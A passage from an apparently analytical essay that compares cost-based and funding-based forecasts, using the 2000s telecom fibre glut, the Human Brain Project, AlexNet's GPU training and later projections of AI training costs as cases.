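| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 64 million |

Internet traffic grew about 90-fold between 1994 and 1996, so the popular claim, which implied growth of more than 1,000 percent a year, was roughly true for those two years. After that, traffic about doubled each year. Most of the later figures are estimates, because internet providers did not publish their traffic, and Coffman and Odlyzko use "doubling" for anything from 70 to 150 percent growth a year. They also worked for AT&T, which competed with the new networks and so had an interest in the result. But even another consulting firm's higher estimate was only 200 percent a year, far below the popular claim.

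Published statistics from academic networks made it possible to test whether new capacity creates its own traffic. When Britain's JANET doubled its link to the United States in 1998, traffic rose by less than a third. The Swiss network SWITCH tripled its transatlantic link that December, but traffic growth sped up only briefly. Over almost five years its traffic grew 88 percent a year, while its capacity grew 165 percent.

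### Why investors did not check

In 1998, before much of the money was spent, Coffman and Odlyzko first published their estimate that internet traffic was doubling every year. But few outsiders could confirm it. CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet, complained in 2001 that there had been no real data since 1995, when the US government stopped running the main network.

Few investors did the arithmetic, and poor data do not explain why. strategy+business' *Irrational Exuberance* describes investors who assumed the internet's early growth would continue far into the future, and who often relied on other investors' checks instead of making their own. In effect, they treated other people's funding as evidence that a network would be profitable. At the equipment makers, credit staff were supposed to examine a start-up's business plan before approving a loan, but the sales staff wanted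 to close the deal and usually had more influence. The stock market rewarded carriers for how much they spent and how many cities they entered, even if they had few customers.

A company could also forecast demand correctly and still fail. In a 2023 message to NANOG, a mailing list for network operators, Odlyzko explained that Global Crossing had planned its transatlantic cable on the assumption that traffic would double every year. He learned this as a consultant in lawsuits after the crash. The company wrongly expected rivals to struggle to obtain undersea fibre, cable-laying ships and permits. Many succeeded, drawn in by the more extravagant forecasts. Odlyzko also blames the failure partly on the company's expansion on land.

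Something similar happened in local telephone service. The new carriers' projected market shares added up to 20 times the actual demand, according to strategy+business. An investor who read only one of the plans might have found it reasonable.

### A glut made mostly by better optics

In 1997 the internet used only a tenth of the bandwidth on American long-distance networks. Voice calls and private data lines used the rest and grew much more slowly. Odlyzko, in *What caused the telecom crash*, gives the shares and growth rates in the first three columns below, and compounding them over four years produces the last:

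| Use | Share of bandwidth, end of 1997 | Growth per year | Size at end of 2001 (total in 1997 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | 45% | 10% | 66 |
| Private data lines | 45% | 40% | 173 |
| Internet | 10% | 100% | 160 |
| Total | 100% | | 399 |

Total demand therefore grew about fourfold. If internet traffic had doubled every 100 days, total demand would have grown about 2,500-fold.

Over the same four years, carriers increased the miles of long-distance fibre fivefold, which alone would have roughly matched real demand. But engineers also learned to send many more colours of light through each strand, each colour carrying its own data, which raised a strand's capacity about a hundredfold. Together, these changes increased potential capacity about 500 times. Odlyzko's *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* compares the 800 gigabits per second that a single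 strand could carry with the roughly 140 that the busiest American route carried.

Dreazen cites an estimate that only 2.7 percent of installed fibre was in use in 2002, and The Seattle Times and Deseret News put the share at about 5 percent. These figures exaggerate the waste because, as Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* points out, carriers deliberately leave room for growth. Laying spare strands while a trench is open is sensible, since digging a second trench costs much more than the extra fibre. The same article estimates that traffic used 5 to 15 percent of the capacity that internet carriers had fully equipped.

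Some analysts denied that there was a glut. Deseret News' *Is glut killing fiber-optic firms* reported in February 2002 that most routes between major cities were filling up, while few homes and businesses had fibre connections. Both observations are consistent with a glut. The channels in service on a route can be nearly full while most of its strands lie unused, and a carrier can light another strand without digging. But the lack of local connections did reduce demand. The Seattle Times describes unused cable that ended just yards from the buildings it was meant to serve because its owners had run out of money.

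### Bankruptcies and cheap assets

Dreazen reports that bandwidth prices fell by an average of 65 percent in each of two years. After those two years, a carrier that doubled its traffic annually would have been selling four times as much capacity at about 12 percent of the original price, so its revenue would have fallen by about half. Many carriers had borrowed on the assumption that revenue would soar.

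Global Crossing, 360networks, XO Communications and many others filed for bankruptcy. WorldCom, which had used billions of dollars in false accounting to hide its troubles, followed in July 2002 with what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history. Level 3 survived with $500 million from a group led by Warren Buffett, but its shares had lost more than 95 percent of their value. Some insiders did well, including Global Crossing's founder, who sold $734 million of stock before the collapse, according to the Herald-Standard's *Telecom company executives say service won't be disrupted*.

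Powell told the Senate that the American industry had lost about $2 trillion in market value and nearly 500,000 jobs in two years. Noam (2006) puts the worldwide fall in share values at $4 trillion. Both market-value figures cover all of telecommunications, including mobile networks, and measure falling share prices rather than money spent on cable. Resale prices are a better measure of what the builders lost. Caslon cites an OECD estimate that between 2000 and 2004 American companies sold more than $30 billion of international networks to foreign buyers for $4 billion, or about 13 cents on the dollar.

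A buyer at that price has a large advantage. To earn 10 percent a year, the owner of a network that cost $1 billion needs $100 million in profit, while someone who bought it for $130 million needs only $13 million. The new owner can charge much less, which helps customers but can bankrupt a competitor that still has its original debts.

### What happened to the spare capacity

Service continued through the crash. Powell counted 23 bankruptcies of wireline and fixed-wireless companies since November 2001, none of which caused more than minor disruption for customers. Cheap capacity let network operators run their links well below full load, which gave users faster responses.

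Most of the spare capacity went unused for much longer. In 2001 Coffman and Odlyzko thought that supply and demand might roughly balance within a few years. *Traffic Jam Could Lift Telecom* (Haley, 2003) reported a forecast by the research firm IDC that traffic would grow 29-fold between 2002 and 2007, or nearly double each year. Yet if every use in the table above had kept growing at its 1997 rate, total demand would not have reached 500 times its 1997 level until about 2010. It would have taken even longer if growth had slowed, as WorldCom's Vint Cerf expected when he put growth at 40 percent for 2003.

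Odlyzko told the NANOG mailing list that much of the fibre from around 2000 was probably never used, because better fibre came on the market before it could be. But carriers had often laid four conduits and pulled cable through only one, and some later ran new fibre through the others without digging again. If he is right, the trenches and conduits stayed useful longer than the fibre investors had paid for. Odlyzko called this an impression and asked list members for data.

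### Fibre and AI data centres

Several features of the fibre boom could recur with AI data centres:

- Companies may each build for the same future customers, as the fibre carriers did.
- Suppliers may help pay for their own sales. The investor Tunguz compares Lucent's loans with Nvidia's financing of its customers.
- Technical progress may lower the price of the service faster than demand grows.

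The AI build-out differs from the fibre build-out in other ways, above all in how long the assets last. An empty conduit can sit unused for ten years and still meet later demand, but AI chips lose value too quickly for that. At the rate that Cottier and colleagues assume, a chip keeps only about 7 percent of its value after eight years. Buildings and power connections last longer, more like conduits, so a failed data-centre company might leave behind a useful site even if its chips were nearly worthless.

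New chips also don't improve old ones, whereas better optics let fibre already in the ground carry far more data. A chip breakthrough would therefore be less likely to create a sudden glut from equipment companies had already bought, but it would make that equipment obsolete sooner.

Most of the fibre was unused when the carriers finished laying it, whereas AI companies generally start using new chips soon after installing them. Early use makes it easier to notice a collapse in demand before spending more. But it does not guarantee a profit, since the carriers' revenue fell while their traffic doubled. Investors also need to know what customers pay, and whether those customers are spending their own income or money borrowed from a supplier.

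### Verdict on the two arguments

The long-distance networks were funded and built, and they carried data as intended. Some of the capacity eventually became useful, but most of the first investors did not get their money back.

A forecaster using the cost-based argument might have wrongly predicted that nobody would pay for a dozen overlapping networks. One using the funding-based argument would have been right that companies would lay the cable but wrong about whether investors would recover their money. The funding itself helped cause the losses, because each additional network added to the glut and lowered the price that all of them could charge.

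Private investors chose a technology that worked and that people eventually wanted, which Japan's government had not managed with its inference machines. But their choice was easier, because telephone companies already used fibre. They also lost far more money than the Fifth Generation project cost. Having their own money at risk did not make them check the one number their plans depended on. Government agencies repeated the same number, so the case gives no reason to think a state would have forecast demand better.

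## The Human Brain Project and deep learning on graphics chips

In October 2013 the European Commission launched the Human Brain Project, a ten-year programme to model the human brain in computers, with about €1 billion in promised funding. A year earlier, three researchers at the University of Toronto had won an image-recognition contest with a neural network, a program made of simple connected units loosely inspired by brain cells. They had trained the network, later called AlexNet, on two graphics cards made for video games. It had no large programme behind it, but it influenced the AI of the 2020s more than anything the European project produced.

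### Markram's ten-year promise

The project's founder, Henry Markram, was a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne who already led Blue Brain, a Swiss simulation project. In July 2009 he told a TED conference in Oxford that he would simulate the whole human brain. *The Human Brain Project Hasn't Lived Up to Its Promise* (2019) quotes him as saying, "We can do it within 10 years." That November, a rival researcher at IBM announced that his team had simulated a cat's brain, and Markram publicly disputed the claim, according to Scientific American.

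Markram similarly claimed that the European project could simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade. Many neuroscientists doubted this, as Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* reports. The formal proposal was more cautious and left the date open. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), a review for the Commission by five outside experts, quotes the proposal's aim as building a shared computing infrastructure and "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain".

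The project's bold goal may have helped it win funding. Timothy O'Leary, a Cambridge neuroscientist outside the project, told Scientific American that it might not have been funded without a "ridiculously ambitious goal". DARPA's director had also used ambitious commitments to seek funding in 1983, when he added military demonstrations with set dates to the Strategic Computing program.

### The sum announced and the sum delivered

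Half of the Human Brain Project's planned €1 billion had to come from national research agencies and other sponsors, according to Prospect's *Why we shouldn't map the brain*. The project received €607 million, of which the EU paid €406 million. If the EU's share was meant to be €500 million, it paid 81 percent of that, while the other sponsors paid €201 million, or 40 percent of theirs.

The split between EU funding and partners' contributions is probably right, because *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*, a brochure the Human Brain Project published as it ended, says the €607 million includes partners' contributions. Pipa and colleagues, however, describe the whole amount as EU funding.

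Anyone who took the headline figure as the actual budget overestimated the budget by about two-thirds. Readers of early reports on Japan's Fifth Generation project had made the same mistake by counting company funding that never arrived.

The funding came in four phases, and laboratories competed for grants in each one. This gave the Commission several chances to change course, which it needed to do within a year.

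### The revolt of 2014

In 2014 Markram and the two other members of the executive committee cut much of the project's work on cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces perception, memory and thought. A network of 18 laboratories left. That July more than 150 scientists protested in an open letter to the Commission, and within days more than 500 had signed. Science|Business' *Brainstorm* (2014) quotes the letter's claim that the project was not "well-conceived or implemented". The signatories threatened a boycott and complained of opaque decisions. They also rejected the narrow focus on simulation because they thought neuroscience needed more basic research before a simulation could be useful.

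John McCarthy had objected to the Fifth Generation on similar grounds. Critics of both projects accepted that the sponsor could pay, but thought the plan depended on discoveries nobody had yet made.

A mediation committee of 27 people recommended fewer priorities, long-term objectives achievable in the time available, and the return of cognitive neuroscience. In February 2015 the project's board of directors replaced the three-person executive committee with a larger board. Markram later said that some neuroscientists "were not ready to be united under a single vision". Senior management changed several more times between 2016 and 2020.

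### From a simulated brain to a research platform

After Markram left the leadership, the project concentrated on tools that other scientists could use. In 2016 it opened six computing platforms, which were largely separate at first. It later combined them into EBRAINS, an online collection of brain data, models and simulation software.

Nobody simulated a whole human brain. The best software on the fastest supercomputers could simulate about 1 percent of one, according to The Conversation's *The Human Brain Project*. The project's detailed map of CA1, a region important for memory, contains about 5 million neurons, roughly one in every 20,000 in the brain.

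The project's defenders credit it with a three-dimensional atlas of about 200 brain areas, two brain-inspired computers that outside researchers can use, and models of individual patients' brains. A French trial with 356 participants is testing whether such models help surgeons find where epileptic seizures start. The trial had not yet reported results when Pipa and colleagues finished their review in July 2024. They also count more than 3,000 publications, 92 patent filings and 12 new companies, and conclude that the project changed several fields of brain research.

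Yves Frégnac, a neuroscientist who took part in the Human Brain Project, was less impressed. "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain," he told Scientific American. Fred Wolf, a physicist who left after signing the open letter, had expected a conceptual breakthrough from ten years of work and saw none.

The review is favourable partly because many of its measures count what the project produced. A project with 500 researchers and €607 million will publish a lot whether or not its central idea works. Usage figures are better evidence. EBRAINS had 8,475 returning users when the project ended, while ICOT's inference machines found almost no users outside the Fifth Generation project. EBRAINS still needed public money. The Commission rejected a request for €38 million in March 2023, then reopened the call and granted that sum in January 2024 to develop the platform until 2026.

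The project built the infrastructure it had proposed but not the proposed emulation of the brain. Even the favourable reviewers write that linking the brain's smallest parts to behaviour is "still in its early phase". Markram's ten-year forecast failed, whether counted from 2009 or from 2013.

### Chips that gamers paid for

Neural networks were out of fashion for much of their history, and most AI researchers had given up on them by the early 1970s. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues showed how to train networks with several layers by backpropagation, which compares the network's answer with the correct one and adjusts the connections layer by layer, starting from the output. The method worked on small problems such as handwritten digits, but large photographs needed far more computation than most researchers had access to.

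The solution came from the graphics processing unit (GPU), the chip that draws the pictures in a video game. A high-definition screen has about two million pixels, and a game may redraw them 60 times a second. Because the chip can usually work out each pixel's colour without waiting for the others, designers gave GPUs hundreds of simple arithmetic units that run at the same time.

Training a neural network involves the same kind of work. In one layer of AlexNet, each of 4,096 artificial neurons multiplies 4,096 inputs by its own weights and adds up the results. That takes 16.8 million multiplications per image. No neuron's total depends on another's, so a GPU can compute many of them at once, while an ordinary processor has to compute most of them one after another.

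Gamers bought enough of these chips to cover the cost of designing them, just as PC buyers had covered the cost of the processors in ASCI Red. The chips were cheap, but they were of little use to scientists who could not easily program them. At first, scientists had to write their calculations as operations on images. In 2007 Nvidia, the leading maker of GPUs, released CUDA, software that let programmers use the chips for ordinary calculations.

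Nvidia paid to develop CUDA years before AI was a significant market. *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025), a history published by the Computer History Museum, describes CUDA as a fairly niche product at the time, meant for general uses beyond graphics. A forecaster who knew how much Nvidia was spending on CUDA could have inferred that the company hoped for new customers, but not that AI researchers would be the most important of them.

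Some researchers used GPUs for neural networks before CUDA. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) lists papers on neural networks and GPUs from 2004 onwards, including a 2006 system for reading documents. By the late 2000s, Hinton's students in Toronto were using GPUs for speech recognition, with good results. In 2011 DanNet, a GPU-trained network from Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland, won four image-recognition contests. Hsu writes that these wins did not change the field because the image sets were small.

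### AlexNet

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, had already led a project to build a much larger set, ImageNet, which collected millions of photographs from the web and paid online workers to label them. In 2010 she started a yearly contest based on part of it. Programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories after learning from about 1.2 million labelled examples. In the first two years, the best entries improved only slightly.

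Ilya Sutskever, one of Hinton's students, believed that neural networks would improve with more data. In 2011 he persuaded another student, Alex Krizhevsky, to train one on ImageNet. Krizhevsky had already written CUDA software for this type of network. He extended it to run on two GPUs and spent about a year adjusting and retraining the network on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house.

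The two Nvidia GTX 580 cards had only three gigabytes of memory each, so the whole network could not fit on one. Krizhevsky put half of the neurons on each card and let the cards exchange data only at certain layers, to limit how much communication slowed the work. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton reported in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that training took five to six days.

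In the 2012 contest, a program could make five guesses for each photograph, and the judges counted an error if all five were wrong. The Toronto entry had an error rate of 15.3 percent and the runner-up 26.2 percent. No previous winner had come close to such a lead. Some experienced vision researchers were unconvinced at first, but neural networks soon took over the field.

The cards sold for about $500 each at launch. Together they had a peak speed of about 3.2 trillion operations per second, compared with 1.8 trillion for ASCI Red, which had cost at least $46 million in 1996. This comparison overstates the cards' advantage because they reached that speed only with less precise arithmetic, but neural networks do not need great precision.

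AlexNet's full cost was more than $1,000, because that figure leaves out the year of Krizhevsky's work, the labelling of ImageNet, Nvidia's spending on CUDA and decades of university research. The contest entry was also a variant of the network in the paper, so it may have needed more than one week of training. The low price of the cards mattered because it let two students try the idea without seeking a large grant.

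Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that their results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". AI companies bought many more chips rather than wait for faster ones, so the computation in the largest training runs grew much faster than the speed of any single chip.

### The same network on far fewer machines

In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 conventional processor cores to train a large network that learned to recognise cats. The next year Adam Coates and colleagues matched it with a few GPU servers. Hooker puts their hardware at two conventional cores and four GPUs, though that may describe one server rather than the whole system. The exact reduction in hardware is therefore uncertain, but it was clearly very large.

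Most of the saving came from choosing a more suitable chip, since a year of ordinary progress could not have saved nearly as much. Anyone estimating the price of deep learning from Google's experiment would have thought that only a few rich companies could afford it, even though Krizhevsky was already training AlexNet at home.

### Moravec's forecast from the retina

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted in the 1990s that AI would advance when researchers got cheap, fast computers. Unlike most people who argue from cost, he worked out how much computing AI would need, when that much would become affordable and who would then pay for it.

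*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) estimates the brain's computing power from that of the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, roughly ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times larger, so Moravec estimated that matching it would take 100 trillion instructions per second.

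The last step assumes that a piece of brain does about as much computing as a piece of retina of the same size, which nobody could check. Anders Sandberg, commenting on the paper, used the connections between groups of neurons instead and got a figure 100 times higher. But Moravec thought computing per dollar was doubling every year, and at that rate a hundredfold error would have moved the date by less than seven years.

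He expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS before 2030. In Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalled how he had arrived at this date after several earlier forecasts:

| Time of forecast | Computing needed (operations per second) | How and when it would arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | An Apollo-scale effort costing a few billion dollars, in about 10 years |
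| Late 1970s | Not restated | A supercomputer, in about 20 years, with as much effort as the weapons laboratories made |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer, by about 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 100 trillion | A $1,000 personal computer, by about 2030 |

Moravec raised his estimate of the computing needed by a factor of 100 but lowered the sum he expected anyone to spend from billions of dollars to $1,000. He had learned from experience that nobody would fund an Apollo programme for AI. Moravec (1998) described in *Power and Presence* how AI researchers had used $10 million computers in the mid-1960s, $1 million computers in the 1970s and $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. Their budgets had shrunk as fast as prices, so for 30 years their programs ran at about 1 MIPS. AI researchers began to benefit from faster chips only after 1990, when the machines could hardly get any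 cheaper.

He did not expect anyone to use a supercomputer instead. The best supercomputers of 1998 cost tens of millions of dollars and could do a few million MIPS. He thought their successors would have enough power for human-level AI within a decade, but he asked why anyone would tie up a $20 million machine to produce one artificial human when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". He concluded that humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000.

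### How the forecast turned out

Moravec's price forecast has held up well. In 2010, two GTX 580 cards offered about 3.2 trillion operations per second for $1,000. That figure had to double only five times in 20 years to reach 100 trillion by 2030, much slower than the yearly doubling Moravec had seen. This comparison favors his forecast, because a graphics card reaches its peak speed only on some kinds of calculation. But Grace (2015) found that more general hardware prices were also within about a factor of three of his curve. Moravec became less confident, and by 2009 he expected to need another 20 to 30 years, according to AI Impacts' *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*.

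Moravec underestimated what people would pay. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware OpenAI used to train GPT-4 cost about $800 million, or 800,000 times Moravec's threshold. In a small model he built in 1998, the price of computing halves every year, so a buyer who spends twice as much gets the same power a year earlier. Spending 800,000 times as much is nearly 20 doublings, which brings the date forward by almost 20 years.

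Moravec's $1,000 threshold was too low even for a machine that replaces one worker. AI Impacts calculated that a $1,000 "brain" working 40 hours a week for a few years would cost about 16 cents an hour, while its work could be worth several hundred times that. A trained model is also more useful than one artificial human because its owner can copy it. Moravec knew this, since in the same paper he imagined big computers "at the factory" that would train programs for huge numbers of cheaper robots. If he had divided the cost of the factory's computer among all those robots, a $20 million machine would not have looked like a waste.

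He was right that private money would eventually matter more than public money. In the published discussion of his paper, he predicted that market forces would "generate investment dwarfing any government program". He expected household and commercial robots to drive this investment, but the large spending of the 2020s went to data centres.

The link between faster hardware and better AI is harder to assess. Robin Hanson challenged Moravec on it in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), pointing out that if progress depended on the speed of the typical researcher's computer, funders could speed it up by dismissing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. He also suspected that some parts of AI lacked knowledge rather than speed. Another commentator, Włodzisław Duch, warned that the Fifth Generation project had promised a great many logical inferences per second and "not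 much came out of it".

Later events support both sides. In 2008 an IBM supercomputer passed a thousand trillion operations per second, ten times what Moravec thought a brain needed, but it brought no one close to human-level AI. Moravec could answer that its owners used it for other things, as he had predicted they would. AlexNet supports him more directly, because a method from the 1980s began to beat its rivals once students could afford enough computing. But AlexNet also needed ImageNet, which fits Hanson's point about knowledge.

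### Hooker's hardware lottery

Moravec treated computing power mostly as a single quantity that AI researchers had or lacked. Hooker argues that the kind of hardware matters too. She calls it a "hardware lottery" when an idea wins because it suits the available machines and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Hooker's main example of an idea that failed for decades before it succeeded is neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors spent so much time moving data to and from memory that large networks were too slow to train. The special AI machines of the period did not help. Hooker includes the Fifth Generation computers and the Connection Machine among those whose designers had favoured logic programming. Neural networks therefore gave poor results in 1990 partly because of the computers they ran on,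 and a funder who judged the idea by those results would have rejected it.

Moravec's own experience supports her. In 1992 he spent a sabbatical at Thinking Machines trying to run a robot program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors. He wrote about half a dozen versions, but the processors spent so long exchanging data that he never got more than about 40 MIPS. That was only about twice the 20 MIPS of his desktop workstation, which cost far less.

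Hooker admits that her argument is hard to test, since nobody can rerun history with different chips. It also does not explain why the AlexNet breakthrough came in 2012. Suitable hardware was necessary, but GPUs had been available to neural-network researchers since at least 2004. The breakthrough came after ImageNet had supplied the data and Krizhevsky had written fast software.

Hooker worries that chips designed for today's neural networks will make other ideas look worse than they are. She cites capsule networks, an alternative design for computer vision that ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but badly on GPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about text diffusion, a possible rival to the transformer, the design behind most language models. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) is more optimistic, noting that researchers can also influence what chip makers build,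 for instance by writing software for a new type of chip before it goes on sale. Influencing chip makers has become easier for researchers working on popular methods, which have large markets. This helps much less with an idea that has no customers yet, and a new chip cost $30 to $80 million to develop by Hooker's 2020 figures.

### Why neither argument could have found AlexNet

In 2011 AlexNet was a student project with no public budget. A forecaster looking at costs could have correctly concluded that a university could afford two graphics cards. But the same was true of thousands of other student projects, nearly all of which had no comparable effect, so cost could not have helped the forecaster choose among them.

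Funding would have been a worse guide. Someone who believed that important ideas attract large sums would have looked at the Human Brain Project, which was then competing for its €1 billion, and ignored the neural network Alex Krizhevsky was training on graphics chips in his bedroom.

Even Moravec, who had correctly expected cheap computers to revive AI, would probably have failed to predict deep learning on graphics chips. In 1998 he thought other methods of learning and control were "much superior" to neural networks for robots. When a commentator suggested that specialised chips might help AI, he agreed that graphics hardware was a good example of their benefits, but added that the advantage "may be fleeting".

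The useful evidence available in 2011 was technical. GPU-trained networks had improved speech recognition and won several image contests, a much larger set of labelled photographs was available, and other methods were making little progress on it. A specialist who knew all this could have judged that neural networks had a good chance of winning. It would have been much harder to predict that this team would do it, or that the win would lead to an industry.

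The contrast between the Human Brain Project and AlexNet supports only limited conclusions. The European project mainly aimed to understand the brain, while AlexNet was built to label photographs. Historians also chose AlexNet after it had won, whereas the European Commission had to choose its project in advance. A fair comparison would set the Human Brain Project against all the small AI projects of 2012, including the many now forgotten.

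### Verdict on the two arguments

The Human Brain Project received about 61 percent of its announced funding. It built a research platform that thousands of scientists used, but not the simulated brain that Markram had promised. Financial payback is not a relevant measure for it. AlexNet succeeded although nobody had funded it as a programme. Its three creators almost certainly recovered the price of the two graphics cards they used, because Google later bought the company they had founded.

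The cost-based argument is of little use for understanding the Human Brain Project, whose critics objected to its science and management. Moravec used the argument to make a good estimate of how fast computing would get cheaper. It failed when he added a spending ceiling, because he compared the price of a supercomputer with the value of one artificial worker rather than the value of a program that millions of people could use.

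The funding-based argument was wrong about both the European project's budget and its main scientific goal. It also gave forecasters no way to notice AlexNet. Gamers and Nvidia had paid for the chips and software for other reasons, so the money that made the breakthrough possible did not appear in any AI budget.

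## Predictions that AI training would soon become unaffordable, 2018–2022

After AlexNet, researchers trained neural networks on more and more chips. In May 2018 OpenAI, the laboratory that later made ChatGPT, reported that the computation used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since AlexNet. Over the next four years, several forecasters tried to work out when such growth would cost more than any company or government could pay. They were right that growth at that rate could not last, but some expected spending to level off and AI research to turn away from ever larger models, and neither happened.

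### A doubling every 3.4 months

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) measures computation in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations per second for a day, or about 10²⁰ operations. AlexNet took about 0.006 petaflop/s-days. The largest run in the analysis produced AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go. From AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, the computation used in the largest runs doubled every 3.4 months, which is 11.5-fold growth a year. Chips that doubled in power every two years would have improved only sevenfold over that period.

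Most of the growth came from using more chips at once. Until 2014 most researchers trained on one to eight GPUs because few had the software to use more. From 2014 to 2016 the largest runs used 10 to 100. After that, new training methods and Google's specialised AI chips (TPUs) allowed much larger runs. OpenAI believed the hardware for the largest runs of 2018 had cost only single-digit millions of dollars to buy.

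Some of this growth could happen only once. Alex Krizhevsky had trained AlexNet on about $1,000 worth of graphics cards, although many laboratories could have paid for hundreds of cards. As the software improved, researchers expanded their training runs to the limit of their existing budgets. After that, a larger run required somebody to approve a larger budget.

OpenAI accepted that cost would eventually limit the trend but thought it would be a mistake to be confident that this would happen soon. It considered absolute limits far away because the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. Co-founder Greg Brockman told a US House committee that the company expected the growth to continue for five more years using only proven hardware.

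### When would the money run out?

If the largest run grows by a constant factor each year, and the computation a dollar buys grows by a smaller constant factor, then the cost of the run also grows by a constant factor. The arithmetic is easiest in powers of ten. Let g be the yearly growth of computation and p the yearly growth of price-performance, both in powers of ten, so that tenfold growth counts as 1 and hundredfold growth as 2. The time until the cost reaches a spending ceiling is then:

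```
years left = log10(ceiling ÷ present cost) ÷ (g − p)
```

Suppose a training run costs $10 million today and nobody will ever pay more than $10 billion for one. The ceiling is 1,000 times the present cost, so the base-10 logarithm of the ratio is 3. If the computation per run grows tenfold a year (g = 1) and chips do not improve (p = 0), the cost reaches the ceiling in three years. If computation per dollar instead grows tenfold every four years (p = 0.25), the cost reaches the ceiling in 3 ÷ 0.75, or four, years.

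When costs grow this fast, the exact ceiling hardly matters. Raising it tenfold, to $100 billion, gives only one more year before costs reach it if chips do not improve, and 1.3 more years if they do. The growth rate matters much more, because halving it doubles the time left.

Ryan Carey made this calculation in *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018), two months after OpenAI published its analysis. He put the current cost at $10 million, a rough estimate for AlphaGo Zero that included preliminary experiments. He assumed that computation would double every 3.5 months and that a dollar would buy ten times as much of it every 4 to 12 years. Based on the Manhattan Project and Apollo, he assumed the US government could spend at most 1 percent of GDP, or $200 billion. He set the limit for a company at $20 billion, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google. He concluded that the government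 could keep up with the trend for five to six years, and a company for about three-quarters as long.

A footnote in Carey's post makes a small mistake in allowing for cheaper chips. With a 3.5-month doubling time, computation grows tenfold every 0.969 years, and Carey subtracted 1/12 or 1/4 from this period. But those figures are rates, in powers of ten per year, so he should have subtracted them from the growth rate of 1 ÷ 0.969, or 1.032. Costs would then grow by 0.949 or 0.782 powers of ten a year. The government's ceiling is 20,000 times the cost at the time, or 4.3 powers of ten, so costs would reach it in 4.5 to 5.5 years.

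The table compares Carey's figures with the corrected ones. The last row uses the growth in training costs since 2016 that Cottier and colleagues later measured.

| Calculation | Yearly growth in cost | Years to $20 billion (company) | Years to $200 billion (US government) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carey's figures | 5.2- to 7.7-fold | 3.7–4.6 | 4.9–6.0 |
| Corrected | 6.1- to 8.9-fold | 3.5–4.2 | 4.5–5.5 |
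| At the measured growth rate | 2.4-fold | 8.7 | 11.3 |

Correcting the mistake shortens the estimates by a few months, while using the measured growth rate roughly doubles them. Even the estimates in the last row are probably too short, because Carey's starting cost was high. If runs had cost $10 million in 2018 and grown 2.4-fold a year, GPT-4 would have cost about $600 million in March 2023, whereas Cottier and colleagues estimate $40 million. If costs instead grow at the same rate from GPT-4's $40 million, they reach $20 billion in 2030 and $200 billion at the end of 2032.

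The formula also shows that OpenAI was wrong to call absolute limits far away. The world's yearly hardware budget, a trillion dollars, was 100,000 times Carey's starting cost, and on his corrected assumptions the cost of a single training run would have reached it in 5.3 to 6.4 years.

Carey described his figures as upper bounds and wrote that the trend might end sooner, for example if AI research proved less economically useful. He called Brockman's five-year forecast "a bold prediction according to my models".

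### The trend ended below every ceiling

In April 2021 the LessWrong post *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (alexlyzhov, 2021) added the largest recent models to OpenAI's chart. The computation used in the largest training run had doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018, but less than once between 2018 and 2021. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, just under twice the 1,860 that Carey gives for AlphaGo Zero. A model on the old trend line would have needed about 100 times as much computation as GPT-3 and cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion.

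Readers questioned alexlyzhov's estimate for AlphaStar, a program that played the video game StarCraft, because an earlier calculation was 12 times as high. If the earlier figure was right, the trend was roughly on track. alexlyzhov replied that it probably came from misreading a blog post, and that the new estimate used the numbers in DeepMind's later paper. Another reader then argued that even the new estimate was about three times too high. Outsiders' estimates of a single run can be wrong by a large factor, but in this case the corrections made the slowdown look more severe.

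Cost alone does not explain why the growth stopped. GPT-3 cost perhaps $5 million to $12 million, less than a thousandth of the $20 billion that Carey set as the ceiling for a company. One commenter relayed a suggestion that disruptions to supply and demand had caused a temporary pause. Another asked what anyone had earned to cover even the first $5 million to $12 million, and argued that a larger model needed a purpose. That doubt was closer to the constraint than a comparison with Apollo. By 2021 the growth from catching up with existing budgets had ended, and few companies had yet seen a model that would justify a much larger budget.

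### Lohn and Musser's advice to turn from scale

In January 2022 two researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology extended OpenAI's trend line again, this time to advise policymakers. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, used the rental price of Google's TPUs, about $450 per petaflop/s-day at full speed. The trend called for a run of just over a million petaflop/s-days by the end of 2021, which would have cost more than $450 million. They then worked out when the trend would pass the cost of some famous projects:

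| Comparison | Date at which one training run would cost more |
|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility, a laser-fusion laboratory ($3.5 billion) | October 2022 |
| Search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) | May 2023 |
| One year of Apollo, scaled to today's economy ($450 billion) | October 2024 |
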